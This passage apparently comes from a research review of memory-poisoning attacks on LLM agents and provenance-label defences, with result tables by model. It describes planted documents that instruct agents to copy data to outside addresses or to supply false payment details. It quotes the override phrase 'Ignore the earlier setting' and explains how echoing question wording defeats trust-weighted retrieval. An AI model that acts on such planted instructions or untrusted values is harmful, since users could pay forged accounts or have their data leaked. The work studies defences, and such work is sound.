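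Outside documents also carried 30 planted items. Ten told the agent to copy material to an outside address whenever it did a certain task. Ten contradicted something the user had said. The other ten supplied a detail the user had never given. Between 1 and 40 sessions later, the user made a request that depended on the same topic. Motwani ran five versions of the workload, so each model faced 150 planted items.

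After reading each document, the model decided what to save. When the user made a request that depended on a saved detail, the model received its notes on that detail and either chose one of them or asked the user. Some requests were for an action, such as paying an invoice, and others were only for a draft. Every five sessions, the runtime merged notes on the same topic and kept the newest value.

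Each model ran under three conditions. With no defence, notes had no recorded source. With labels shown, the runtime marked the user's statements as trusted and anything the model wrote after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. Untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions, and a merged note took the lowest trust level and earliest expiry of the notes it combined. The model could read these labels but could also ignore them.

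When labels were enforced, the runtime never merged trusted notes with untrusted ones, and it ranked values from the user above all others. An untrusted note could not start an action. If a requested action would use an untrusted value, the runtime prompted the user to confirm the value, then stored it as the user's statement. The simulated user approved every correct value and mistakenly approved one in ten planted values.

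The table shows the share of planted items that each model saved and the share that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | Saved | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
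| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Under enforcement, no attack succeeded on any model unless the simulated user approved a bad request. The attack success rate on Llama rose from zero to 10.0% when the user approved three in ten planted values, and to 15.3% when they approved five in ten.

Both figures are about a third of the user's approval rate, which is consistent with the runtime's rules. The runtime blocks extra actions and gives priority to the user's own values, so normally only the gap-filling items should reach the user, and these made up a third of the planted items. If that pattern holds, a user who approved everything would let through about a third of the attacks on Llama. Real users can make mistakes much more often than one time in ten, so the 5% is probably optimistic.

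### What models save and what they use

Much of the difference between undefended models arose when they read the documents. Llama saved something from all 108 distinct planted documents. The other five models together saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded ones, which used phrases like "Ignore the earlier setting". They saved plain statements more often, though Claude Haiku saved only 5 of 50, while GPT-6 Luna saved 37. Once an undefended agent had saved a planted item, the attack usually worked.

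Caution at this stage also leaves useful information unsaved. Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, and Haiku saved three, though both saved most of the genuine contact addresses. Even with no defence, Luna lacked the detail it needed for 5% of requests and Haiku for 4%.

With labels shown, the models differed in whether they acted on notes marked untrusted. When the user asked for an action and the agent had only untrusted notes, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used one in 566 cases. Luna used one in 19 of 196 cases, GPT-6.1 Terra in 145 of 214, and Llama in 347 of 349. Luna and Terra come from the same company, so a developer can't infer this behaviour from the vendor.

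Across all six models, in the 990 cases where a model had both trusted and untrusted notes and used one, it always used the trusted one. The labels failed when the agent had no trusted note to use, either because the user had never supplied the detail or because merging had destroyed the trusted note.

These differences help explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* found that source notes in a memory's text gave little protection on small open models, while *When Memory Becomes Authority* found that visible authority labels worked well. Motwani reproduced both results, the first with Llama and the second with most of the hosted models. For Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, enforcement changed the attack success rate by at most about one percentage point. Enforcement is still worth having because a model update could change how the model treats labels.

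Labels also helped with cleanup. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that had carried a planted item. Without recorded sources, 67% to 93% of the saved planted items stayed in memory, depending on the model, compared with none when notes were labeled. Motwani did not measure how many genuine notes were removed too, but some probably would be, because a genuine fact noted in the same session had the same source label.

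### The cost when nobody is attacking

Motwani repeated the runs without the planted items. The first three numeric columns show the share of requests each agent completed correctly without involving the user. The last three show what happened to the remaining requests under enforcement.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | User confirmed a value | Model asked the user | Detail missing |
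|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

All six models reached 86% because of how Motwani designed the workload. Each genuine outside detail cost one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it. If $F$ is the number of outside facts that the agent comes to rely on and $N$ is the number of requests, the share completed without the user is

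$$1 - \frac{F}{N} = 1 - \frac{15}{105} \approx 86\%.$$

The user's workload therefore depends on how often the agent reuses each fact. If the same 15 facts served 1,050 requests, the user would have to help with only 1.4% of them. Reuse wouldn't reduce the user's work at a company that pays a new supplier every time, and the user would have to confirm a new fact whenever a supplier changed its account.

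The choice of model changes only how the user is asked. Llama always proposed the untrusted value, so the runtime had to ask for confirmation about ten times per 100 requests. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user for the value instead, so the runtime never had to ask for confirmation. A confirmation request is easier to answer than a request for the value because it shows the value and its source, but it is also easier to approve without checking.

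### One genuine account number

Suppose the supplier sends a genuine email in session 11 with its new account, ending 4471, and the user asks the agent to pay the supplier in sessions 13, 18 and 40. Under Motwani's rules, an agent that respects labels would handle the number like this:

| Session | Event | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Email arrives | Saves the number | Saves it as untrusted, to expire after 20 sessions | Saves it as untrusted, to expire after 20 sessions |
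| 13 | Payment | Pays | Asks the user, who gives the number | Asks the user, who gives the number |
| 15 | Merging | Keeps the number | Merges the user's answer into the untrusted note | Keeps the user's answer separate and trusted |
| 18 | Payment | Pays | Asks again | Pays |
| 40 | Payment | Pays | Asks again, because the note has expired | Pays |

The undefended agent never asks the user anything, but it would also pay a forged account. The user answers once when labels are enforced and three times when they are only shown, because each merge marks the answer as untrusted again and gives it the email's expiry date.

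This is why labels without enforcement hinder the careful models more. Sonnet completed 75% of requests without the user's help when labels were only shown, compared with 86% when the runtime enforced them. When labels were only shown, 55 of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied, as were 80 of Gemini's 155. Llama avoided this problem by ignoring the labels and using the untrusted values.

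Merging did more damage during an attack. When a planted note contradicted an account the user had stated, the merged note was untrusted and due to expire. Sonnet then lacked a usable detail for 12% of requests, compared with 2% under enforcement.

The runtime applied the weakest-source rule to whole notes, whereas PPMF applies it to separate claims where it can. Motwani notes that *When Memory Becomes Authority* reports a more extreme result, in which giving each merged memory the label of its least permissive source cut task success to about 5%. A runtime that uses this rule should also avoid merging the user's statements with untrusted notes.

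### Defences that discard instead of asking

Enforcement added only one exchange per fact in Motwani's experiment because the agent could ask the user and remember the answer. A defence that drops untrusted information without asking can lose the fact.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, the attack added three short conversations that stated a false answer. These 360 conversations made up about 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis's content screening rejected none of them.

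Aegis also ranks memories by relevance and trust. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of memory $m$ for question $q$ is

$$\operatorname{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \operatorname{sim}(q,m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m),$$

where $\operatorname{sim}(q,m)$ is the memory's similarity to the question. The trust value $\tau(m)$ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted content. A trusted memory therefore ranks higher only while the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$.

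With the shipped weights, $w_s = 0.60$ and $w_t = 0.15$, this limit is 0.175. The false conversations echoed the questions' wording, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. This exceeded the limit, so ranking by trust had no measurable effect. Changing the weights to $w_s = 0.45$ and $w_t = 0.35$ raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

The stronger setting can also bury the right answer. Suppose the supplier's genuine email has a similarity of 0.9 to a question about its account, and an old conversation about the supplier's delivery times has a similarity of 0.4. Their scores are

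$$0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.45 \times 0.4 + 0.35 \times 0.7 = 0.425,$$

so the less relevant memory ranks higher. The agent receives only the top 15 memories, and enough trusted ones can push the email off the list.

Karunanidhi tested this case by marking the memories that contained the answers as untrusted, with no attack present. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and none of the needed evidence reached the model for any question. The model usually responded that it could not answer, which is better than a false answer but does not help the user. In another test, most untrusted memories were harmless and irrelevant to the question, and the same weights raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved memories may be untrusted, instead of penalising their scores, but has not tested this.

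Cerruti and colleagues found a similar loss when they filtered records of what an agent was allowed to do. Their filter kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant permissions. With no attacker present, this cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions because their records also cited a colleague who lacked that authority. It kept some false ones whose records cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed.

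Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three updates worked much better, cutting unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average across procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Legitimate actions rose slightly, but the model had to read up to three times as much text when writing its memory. The benefit also depended on timing. In a small procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

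### Studies that found little cost

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy. The margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points either way, so a small loss is still possible. The defences used 0% to 4.5% more tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

One of the four was a provenance check that blocks content from anyone but the user. The test data didn't record where messages came from, so the software treated every message as the user's and the check never blocked anything. The test therefore doesn't show how much legitimate work the check would disrupt in a mailbox full of supplier emails.

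A check can also withhold relevant information with little effect on accuracy. One defence used a model to judge each retrieved memory and withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and found good reason to withhold only two. Twenty-six of the other 48 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. Such losses may matter more when an agent is making a payment, because a single note may hold the account number.

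In *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the memory process at a time across 11 models. Changing how the system handled conflicting or untrusted records changed accuracy by only 3–5% when there was no attack, but changed attack success by up to 62%. Quarantining records from untrusted sources almost eliminated attacks that came through tools. It did much less against MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary user messages, presumably because the system treated those messages as trusted.

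Retrieving more memories made agents more accurate but also easier to attack. When Zang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved records from one to seven in four existing memory systems, accuracy without an attack rose from 25–29% to 53–64%, and attack success rose from 5–12% to 36–54%. Reducing retrieval therefore lowers the risk partly by making the memory less useful, whereas a provenance rule can block an untrusted value and leave the rest of the memory available.

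### How studies count a confirmation

Louck reports that TMA-NM kept 100% of legitimate utility, and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* reports the same for PPMF in its main tests. Motwani's 86% seems to contradict them, but all three designs would stop the first payment to an account known only from an email until the user confirmed it. The studies count that payment differently:

| Study | How it counts a legitimate action that needs one confirmation | Reported result |
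|---|---|---|
| Louck | Reports it separately; the utility score covers actions with two independent trusted sources | 100% of actions with two sources |
| *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* | Begins the test with the confirmation already on record | 100% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Counts it as completed if the reviewer accepts, and counts approvals separately | 89–97%, depending on the model, if the reviewer is always right |
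| Motwani | Reports it separately from requests completed without the user | 86% without the user; 96% for Llama with confirmed requests included |

Kolluri and colleagues' completion rate at $k$ would avoid the confusion by giving separate figures for no approvals and for at most one approval per task. A company needs both figures, because the first shows how much work the agent does alone and the second shows whether the defence prevents any legitimate work.

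The number of approvals and the quality of the reviewer matter too. In a simulation of PerMIT with 120 users, Jiang and colleagues found that relying on other people's confirmations reduced approvals by an average of 2.36 per user, or 38%, which implies a drop from about six to four. When they replaced a perfect reviewer with a small language model, the average task score for an agent using Kimi-K2.5 fell from 91% to 71%. The PPMF study did not measure how repeated confirmations would tire users.

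### Attackers who adapt

Motwani's planted texts were simple templates that did not change in response to a defence. A real attacker could try many versions and revise the ones that fail. Motwani notes that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken prompt-injection defences reported to stop nearly all fixed attacks. Motwani's main source for this is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues.

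The low rates with labels shown are therefore weaker evidence than those with labels enforced. Sonnet's 0% with labels shown depends on how the model responds to text, and an attacker can keep rewriting that text. The enforced rules don't depend on wording, so an attacker can't make an email count as a statement from the user by rewriting it. The attacker would have to get the runtime to record the wrong source or get a person to approve the value. Even for attacks like those in the test, zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

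Other researchers have only partly tested attackers who adapt. Louck's tests of TMA-NM included attackers who knew how it worked and wrote false confirmations into their text. TMA-NM stopped all 4,032 attempts in the study, including simpler ones, but the attacks appear to have been prepared in advance rather than revised after each failure. Jiang and colleagues simulated attackers who adapted to PerMIT's rules for shared memory, using assumed error rates for the reviewers. Their simulation leaves open whether an attacker could find text that fools a live reviewer.

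The simulated office also made retrieval easier than it would be in practice, because every note had an exact topic label. The agent never confused two suppliers or had to search by similarity, the method Karunanidhi's attack exploited. However, labelling a whole session as untrusted probably made the defence look more burdensome than one that tracks each fact separately.

The simulated user always knew the right answer when the agent asked for a detail. A real clerk asked for the supplier's new account number might copy it from the forged email, and the runtime would then store the thief's account number as the user's own statement.
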